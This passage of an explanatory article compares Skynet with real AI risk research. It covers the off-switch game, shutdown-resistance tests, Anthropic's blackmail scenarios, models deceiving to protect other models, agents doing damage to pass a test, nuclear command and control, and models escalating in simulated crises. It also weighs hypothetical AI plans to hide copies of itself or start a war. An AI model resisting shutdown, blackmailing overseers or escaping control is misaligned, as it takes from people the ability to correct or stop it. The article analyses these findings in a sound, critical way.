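| Act at once | +10 | −5 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

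Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the two alternatives. With *U* for the action's value, it is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, here 6. The second is the harm the human prevents, here 2. The gain is the smaller term, 2, so the robot has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone.

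Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. The human has no harm to prevent, so the second term is zero and so is the gain from waiting. Waiting and acting are both worth 10. But if the robot thinks there is even a 1% chance that the human will wrongly switch it off, waiting is worth only 9.9, and the robot does better to disable the switch and act.

An uncertain robot puts up with a lot more human error. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

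0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 6 − 8e

This is more than the 4 from acting at once as long as *e* is below 25%.

Skynet behaves like the robot that is certain, which sees a panicking operator only as a source of error. When Skynet's operators panic and try to switch it off, nothing in the film suggests that it takes this as evidence that it might be doing something wrong.

The game leaves out much of what makes the real problem hard. It assumes that the robot's aim is to serve the human, which developers don't know how to guarantee. It also assumes that the human judges the action fairly well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a machine following this logic would overrule anyone it considered incompetent enough. And in the game the robot can learn the action's value only from the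 human. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

A robot that is unsure about everything is also less useful, because it keeps stopping to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

Researchers have since tested how much the result depends on the original model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error, because the bell curves and the specific type of human error assumed in the original are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models humans with limited reasoning and again finds that the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human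 wants.

Today's language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but developers can train them to respond to a request to stop in much the same way. Thorstad compares this to a dog with something disgusting in its mouth. The dog wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner says to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, particularly if it takes the request as a warning that something has gone wrong.

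Elliott Thornley and others are instead training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. They have tested this on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to extend the game. An ordinary agent presses the button if that lets it reach more coins. Thornley's agents choose the longer and shorter games about equally often, and collect coins efficiently in each. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because an agent that could do a great deal of good by running longer would still end early about half the time.

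### Shutdown tests

In experiments that began in 2025, which Thorstad reviews, Palisade Research tested whether thirteen leading language models would resist shutdown while working through a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

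Those rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's was still 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if that interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. Telling it that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

The simplest explanation is that the models had two conflicting orders, to solve the problems and to stop, and followed the first. Nobody had told them that stopping was more important. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this on three leading models by clarifying the instructions. When they told the models how to shut down, the resistance disappeared.

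The models also stopped resisting when the researchers gave them a reason for the shutdown, which was that the developers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This is the most telling result in the series, because a model that was trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that. The result fits confusion about the task much better than it fits self-preservation.

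This behaviour can be harmful even when it comes from confusion. Grok 4 kept working in two-thirds of runs despite fairly plain instructions to allow the shutdown. People who need to stop a system in an emergency, like the operators in *Terminator 2*, may not have time to find the wording that works.

In February 2026, Palisade also published a demonstration in which a language model controlling a physical robot resisted being turned off. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it.

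### The blackmail scenarios

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenarios look more like self-preservation. In the best-known one, a model could work out from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then ran versions of the scenario on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%, and GPT-4.1 reached 80%. In some versions the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans. In others the model faced only replacement, and many models still resorted to blackmail, so an unfinished task can't explain all of the results. Instructions not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

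Critics think the models were role-playing. The emails contained little except a threat, a secret and a deadline, which is a familiar setup for blackmail in thrillers, and the models were trained on thousands of thrillers and many stories about hostile AI. Anthropic itself acknowledged that putting the important facts side by side may have pushed the models towards blackmail, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared this kind of research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls.

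Some of Anthropic's data count against the idea that the models misbehaved because they recognised the scenario as fiction. In one version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed in about 55% of runs where its output described the situation as real and about 7% where its output described it as a test. Those descriptions may not match what the model believed, and both figures come from an invented situation. Still, if the model had simply been acting out a story for its examiners, blackmail should have been more common when it identified the situation as a test.

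Even if role-playing explains the behaviour, that offers limited comfort, since an agent that sends a blackmail message because the situation resembles a story has still sent it. Role-playing does affect how well the result predicts other behaviour, because a model that is following a story may act quite differently when the story changes.

### Results since then

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never used blackmail in such scenarios. This could mean that developers can train the behaviour away. But the model's output also often included remarks about being tested, so its low rates on a famous scenario are weaker evidence of safety than the earlier high rates were of danger.

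*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports more recent experiments in which models used deception to try to prevent other models from being shut down. Protecting another model does not help a model survive, so a simple instinct for self-preservation is an even less likely explanation here. The models may have been applying something they learned from human writing about loyalty or harm, or pursuing a goal that the other model was helping with.

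The Hugging Face agents did far more harm than any model in a shutdown experiment, and they did it to pass a test. So far, AI agents seem more likely to do damage in order to complete a task than to avoid being switched off.

### From one shutdown to everyone

A model that resisted every shutdown would still be far from deciding to attack humanity, as Skynet did. In Palisade's test, models that kept running only solved a few more maths problems, which harmed nobody. Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence of how a system would act if it knew its actions would be catastrophic and had heard people ask it to stop for that reason. Nearly every goal that has anything to do with people would give such a system a reason to stop.

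An AI that cared nothing for people would kill them only if it concluded that this was its best plan. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI estimates its chance of finishing its task at 60% if it persuades its operators to wait, 40% if it hides a copy of itself and 5% if it starts a war. It would try to persuade its operators. War has the lowest chance because it would destroy the AI's own electricity supply.

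Skynet also treats all of humanity as a threat, not just its few operators. Any survivor might one day build another off switch, or another AI with different goals, but that is a reason for extermination only if an agent wants to be nearly certain of surviving for a very long time and gives no weight to anything it would destroy on the way. An AI that wanted to finish a task by Friday would have no reason to kill everyone.

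Skynet's decision to attack is less absurd in the film because it already controls the missiles when its operators try to shut it down. It can start a war immediately, but it doesn't have time to persuade them. This fits Tarsney's exception for agents that are close to absolute power. The more power people have already given a system, the less extreme its goals have to be before attacking them looks like a good plan.

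## Would a state let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons?

Skynet can start a nuclear war in *Terminator 2* because the United States has already taken people out of the launch decision. As far as is publicly known, no nuclear-armed state has done this, and seven of the nine have said in some form that they won't. The Soviet Union came closest, but its system still left the final launch step to officers in a bunker. A more likely danger is that people keep the decision but have only minutes to make it, and rely on machine advice that is wrong or that they can't check.

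### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The American system is the best documented.

Land-based missiles from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. Satellites would detect the heat of their engines soon after launch, and ground radars would pick up the missiles minutes later, once they rose above the horizon. Officers look for both kinds of evidence because the same fault is unlikely to affect both an infrared camera and a radar. If the warning seems real, commanders brief the president on a conference call. The president, who alone can order a launch, chooses from a set of prepared options and proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. A command centre then sends a short coded message, and crews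 in missile bases and submarines check it against their own codes before they fire. Detection, briefing and transmission use up much of the half hour, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

| Stage | What software already does | Where the US is adding or exploring AI | What people must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Picks out and tracks possible launches | Weeding out false missile tracks | Watch the results and question odd readings |
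| Assessment | Combines tracks and predicts where missiles will land | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Decision | Displays information and connects the call | Nothing public | The president chooses |
| Order | Encodes and transmits the message | Protecting networks from hackers | Confirm the president's identity and send the order |
| Launch | Prepares and guides the missiles | Nothing public | Check the codes and fire |

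To build Skynet, a government would therefore have to replace people at several points. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that even suggesting this would cause a public outcry, and that doing it would mean changing a command system that cost billions of dollars and has developed over three generations.

The human steps also make it hard for an AI to cause a launch by hacking. It would have to send a message with valid codes over networks that the military keeps separate from the internet, and the crews who received the message would still have to act on it. Faking an attack might be easier. An AI that put false missile tracks on the warning displays wouldn't need launch codes, because the people with authority would order the launch themselves. But the tracks would have to convince both the satellite and the radar operators, and there is no public evidence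 that any AI could do this.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet and American leaders each feared that a first strike by the other side would kill them before they could order retaliation. The United States relied mainly on people to deal with this risk. From 1961 to 1990, the US Air Force always had a command aircraft in the air with a general on board, ready to take over if the commanders on the ground died. The Soviet system, Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 and automated more of the work.

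Most accounts agree on how Perimeter worked. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using sensors that measured ground tremors, light and radiation, and test whether communication lines to the military's General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the lines were dead, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast the launch order to any missiles that had survived.

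Perimeter could automatically detect an attack, check whether the leaders were still in contact, and deliver the order. People had to switch it on beforehand and fire the rockets at the end. Soviet planners considered a version without the crew but rejected it, according to people who worked on the programme.

It's less clear how much choice the crew had. They would have been underground and cut off, with no good way to check a machine's report that their country was under nuclear attack. They could have refused, but all their orders and training directed them to launch.

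Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely because it gave leaders more time to decide. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. This benefit depended on the machine working and on the leader trusting it.

Russian commanders have since said that Perimeter is still in service, but outsiders don't know whether the current version leaves as much of the decision to people as the original did. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand using AI, because faster missiles were leaving the president too little time. American policy instead kept humans in control of launch decisions, but the proposal shows why a government might be tempted to automate them, especially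 one that expects to lose its leaders or its missiles in the first few minutes of an attack.

### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It reported four more within minutes and rated the warning as highly reliable. The two countries were on bad terms, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

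Petrov reasoned that the Americans would start a war with hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new, and as an engineer he knew it had faults. Ground radars showed nothing, but it was too early for them to rule out an attack. He later said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the radars would soon have shown no missiles. But his superiors would have had very little time, and his report would have been their main evidence.

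Petrov's judgment was better than the machine's because he used information it didn't have. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly argues that software may be good at detecting launches, but deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation. This limitation applies less to language models than to older software. A current model could probably reproduce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, if only because his story appears so often in its training data. It might do worse with a false alarm unlike any on record.

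Petrov could also doubt the satellites because he knew roughly how they might go wrong. An officer who receives a warning from a neural network has less basis for doubting it, because the network's workings are largely opaque.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements of the seven states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The statements differ in how much they cover.

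The United States has made the broadest promise. In 2022 the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American one in May 2026. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision, so a government could automate the warning, the assessment and the list of options, ask its leader for a yes or no, and still comply.

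Russia told other governments this year that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (in an unofficial translation) in its nuclear forces. But it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. In October, India repeated to a UN committee its position that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

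The remaining nuclear states are Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. Under a 2022 North Korean law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. This may only mean that officers have orders to fire without waiting for permission, but it is the closest any government has come to announcing a dead hand.

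In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials describe how modest the early commitments were. Chris McGuire recalls that when he suggested in 2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear launch decisions, Pentagon staff found the idea weird. He thinks the commitment got into the 2022 policy partly because officials had bigger things to argue about. Pranay Vaddi describes the statement by Biden and Xi as the same sentence in both countries' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement, but he still counts it as a success.

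The promises leave "in the loop" largely undefined. The Pentagon's 2012 definition for weapons in general required a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, the phrase has in practice meant something different in nuclear command, where people check what the warning systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. A president who spends thirty seconds approving a machine's recommendation would arguably satisfy the first definition, but would satisfy the second only if somebody had actually checked the warning. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

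Other countries also couldn't easily tell whether a state was keeping its promise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) considers international limits unlikely because they would be very hard to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could change its software the day after they left.

The nuclear powers have also resisted outside pressure to go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in November 2025 a UN committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it the next month. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapon states voted against it or abstained. In December 2026, 75 states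 at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

AI Frontiers argues that the promise was easy to make because no political leader would ever hand over the most important decision of their life. This is convincing for presidents who expect to be alive and in contact, but it doesn't cover Perimeter, which was built for use if the leaders were dead.

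### AI in the American system today

The United States is modernising all of its nuclear forces. Richard Correll, the admiral in charge of them, said at a conference in August that the changes include AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. But using AI in nuclear forces doesn't seem to be a priority. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military technology, wrote in June that such uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear example they gave was cybersecurity for the command networks.

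Most of the work on early warning is still in development. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. This September, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Both systems would help people assess a warning but would not choose the response.

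The military also wants to act before an enemy launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, hacking or air strikes to stop missiles from leaving the ground. These depend on predicting what the enemy is about to do. Rhombus, a company that sells such predictions, has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its system reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were right. That figure covers many kinds of predictions and doesn't include a rate for false warnings of an attack, so it can't show how well the system would do in a nuclear crisis. The contract also doesn't prove that the system is part of nuclear command.

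AI could increase the pressure to delegate launch decisions even if no state gives it control of nuclear weapons. The New Republic cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, on the danger of using AI to track other countries' nuclear forces continuously. A government that thinks its enemy can find all its submarines and mobile launchers will be less confident that they would survive a first strike. It then has more reason to fire early, or to build something like Perimeter.

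### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 tested what language models choose when they have to make or recommend nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

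The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are for use in a battle or a limited area, and strategic ones are for attacking the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
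| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single game changes a figure by about seven percentage points. The last column represents three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice it chose something only slightly less extreme, which the accident rule then escalated to all-out war.

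Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Threats didn't work well. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. But a real nuclear alert also has a deadline, and a model that is cautious in a test without one may not be cautious in a real alert.

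*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses single questions instead of a simulated crisis. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the threat. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the answer choices in random order, and got about 380,000 responses.

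In the escalation questions, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, chose one most often, in 23%. A model choosing at random would have done so 40% of the time, because two of the five options were nuclear. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

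The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy, since models often referred to policies such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

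The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons, but they count differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and using a weapon once was enough to count. If a model had a 2% chance of doing so on each turn, independently of the others, its chance of doing so at some point in a game would be

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, did it in 64% of its games, so differences in counting explain only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the set-up. In Payne's games, the model played a national leader who could lose territory and faced an opponent that made threats.

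Neither study shows that a machine would be more or less likely than a president to start a war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Payne's models played only against each other. An earlier study that did include national-security experts found the models more aggressive, though it didn't offer nuclear weapons as an option. Models also face no real consequences in a game, and they may be imitating the generals and leaders in their training data. Other researchers found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, so results can depend on the language used. The models are now several versions old. The multiple-choice format also left out options a real leader would try, such as asking an ally or waiting for more information.

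The inconsistency is the most useful result, because it matters even if no one lets a model decide. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one attempt and negotiations on the next isn't much help as an adviser, and an official who asks it only once won't notice the inconsistency.

### A human decision on a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) argues that leaders under stress would be especially prone to it, and that AI systems make it worse because they often sound confident when they are wrong. He also worries that AI will speed up war, leaving less time to think, and that commanders will receive lists of options that omit more creative, human-centred solutions.

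In air defence, people have kept the formal decision to fire but deferred to a computer. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, so the crew had little time to disagree with the computer and saw little reason to.

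A president would be in a similar position, with even less information of his own. AI Frontiers replies that political leaders have too much confidence in themselves to follow a machine blindly. That may be true of explicit advice, such as "launch now", but it's less reassuring about the steps before that. If software has already dropped some sensor readings as noise, ranked the remaining explanations and removed two options from the list, the president can't overrule choices he doesn't know about, and his advisers may not know about them either.

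The US military already uses AI to help choose targets in conventional war, so officers are growing used to working with it. The scholarly article *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) sets aside runaway superintelligence and looks at how existing systems could influence a government's decision to go to war, which it treats as the nearer danger.

### Could better warnings prevent a war?

The case for using AI in early warning is that existing systems have made frightening mistakes. In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on NORAD's computers as a real Soviet attack. The following June, a faulty chip made American displays show missiles that didn't exist. Agahi suggests that AI could recognise a failing sensor from unusual patterns in its readings, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. McGuire, who helped to write the American promise, calls keeping AI out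 of nuclear command altogether "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. The company Rhombus says its own software has already helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases wasn't preparation for nuclear use.

A rough calculation shows how much better warnings could help. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and a system that never misses one gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

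0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm signalled a real attack would rise to only about 9%. Adding a second system as accurate as the original, with independent errors, would help far more. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and when both sounded, the chance of a real attack would be about 91%.

This is why American officers want both satellites and radar. AI that combines their data could make it easier to see when the two disagree. But if the same software processes both, a single error could produce both warnings. The 91% would then fall back towards 1%, even though the display would look just as convincing.

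Fewer false alarms could also make people less careful. A warning crew that sees a false alarm once in 1,000 days, or about every three years, learns to doubt the system. If the rate fell to once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, most officers would never have experienced a false alarm and would be more likely than Petrov to believe their first one. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts that AI could reduce human error but warns that its limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

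Developers can't fully test how a neural network would perform in a real crisis. They have plenty of recordings of missile tests, but none of a nuclear attack by missile, because there has never been one. A network could do well on every recording and still fail when faced with jamming, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to deceive it.

According to Lin, the safer uses of AI have low stakes, leave time for human review, have clear standards for judging success, and can be isolated if they fail. Software that predicts when a radar will need repair meets most of these conditions, but software used to inform a president whether missiles are coming meets almost none of them, however accurate it is.

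Governments could change one of those conditions, the lack of time. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, and to hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear use. A president who plans to wait until warheads have landed would have time to find out that a warning was false. But by then he might have lost his land-based missiles, his communications or his life. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such losses.

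## Could an AI build and supply an army of robots?

No AI could build and supply a robot army in the near future. Armies already use weapons that steer themselves and software that suggests whom to attack, but people command both. Humanoid robots can do simple factory work but are far from able to fight a war. No country has mines, power stations and factories that run without people, so an AI that killed everyone would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. It would have a much better chance if it waited until industry was automated.

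### Target lists in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used AI systems to suggest targets. According to Common Dreams, one system, the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures to bomb, and another, Lavender, marks people. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched, and at one point listed 37,000 people as potential targets. Israeli officers approve the targets, and Israeli forces, not the AI systems, carry out the strikes.

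Accounts differ on how carefully the officers check targets. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, intelligence officers admit to spending 20 seconds approving a strike. Fortune reports that they mostly confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew Lavender was only 90% accurate. The military says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

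The officers are anonymous, and Fortune couldn't verify what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check such claims without access to the systems. It still concludes that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. The software would largely determine the targets, even though a human would still give every order.

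### Drones in Ukraine

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Pilots fly most small attack drones by live video, and the drones are useless if jamming cuts the connection. Terminal guidance partly solves this problem. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight even if the connection fails.

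A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone with terminal guidance doesn't meet that definition, but Russia's V2U comes closer. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can search for and choose targets by itself, though Russian forces still decide where to send it. CSIS considers it the closest to a fully autonomous drone and says nobody has yet fielded one that handles every step. But CSIS also says in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so even specialists use the term inconsistently.

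One strike by one of these drones takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it has a strong reason to automate more of this work.

Ukraine already has software called Delta that combines information from drones, satellites and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS expects software of this kind eventually to choose targets and assign weapons. Such software would be the closest real counterpart to Skynet's command of its machines, and an AI that controlled it could direct thousands of weapons without building any. But soldiers would still have to charge, arm and launch them. An attack drone usually destroys itself when it hits its target, so the AI would also need a constant supply of new ones.

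### American policy on autonomous weapons

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's main directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each attack, because officers can also exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

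Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep a human choosing the targets. A government could let those weapons choose targets without a human by changing an order.

In June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The same month, a Senate committee backed rules that emphasise human judgment and responsibility, but also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts don't allow anyone to use its models to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

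The Pentagon is also buying many more drones. Its Replicator programme began in 2023 and aimed to field several thousand cheap drones within two years. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials said these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for its 2027 budget.

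On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027. Despite its name, the command is meant to be a human-run headquarters that builds up and supplies drones for the rest of the military.

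International limits are some way off. In November, governments agreed to spend two years developing rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

### Robots that move and work like people

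In the first film, a Terminator drives cars, uses many kinds of gun and repairs its own arm. It hunts its target across Los Angeles for days without recharging.

One of the best-documented trials of humanoid robots took place at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Their maker, the Californian company Figure, reported in November 2025 that the robots had worked ten-hour weekday shifts, lifting sheet-metal parts from a rack and placing them for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. The company aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly, and found that the robots' forearms broke down most often. These are the maker's own figures for one repeated task on a flat floor.

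A success rate of 99% is good for a single movement but poor for a long job. If a repair took 100 such steps and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A robot in a factory can often try again, or wait for someone to help. A robot in a battle may not have time.

Short battery life is another weakness. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, rates its G1 at about two hours on a charge, and Figure claims about five for its newer Figure 03. UBTech, another Chinese company, has built a humanoid that changes its own battery in about three minutes. That works in a factory with a charging station, but a moving army would have to bring its chargers and electricity supply with it.

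Production is small too. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them Chinese. Several companies planned to make between 5,000 and 20,000 each in 2026. Even if they all succeeded, their combined output for the year would be much smaller than the number of drones Ukraine uses in a month.

An AI would have little reason to make its soldiers look like people. Wheeled and tracked robots in Ukraine already carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines. A human shape is more useful in places designed for people, with their stairs, ladders, valves and hand tools. Skynet would need humanoids mainly as mechanics and electricians, and those jobs require far more skill than loading metal parts.

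### What it takes to make a chip or a robot

The closest real thing to Skynet's factories is a plant in Japan where FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001. It can run for up to 30 days without people. But its suppliers have to deliver parts, and people have to maintain the machines. The table shows how much human work still goes into making and using an AI chip.

| Stage | What machines already do | What people still do |
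| --- | --- | --- |
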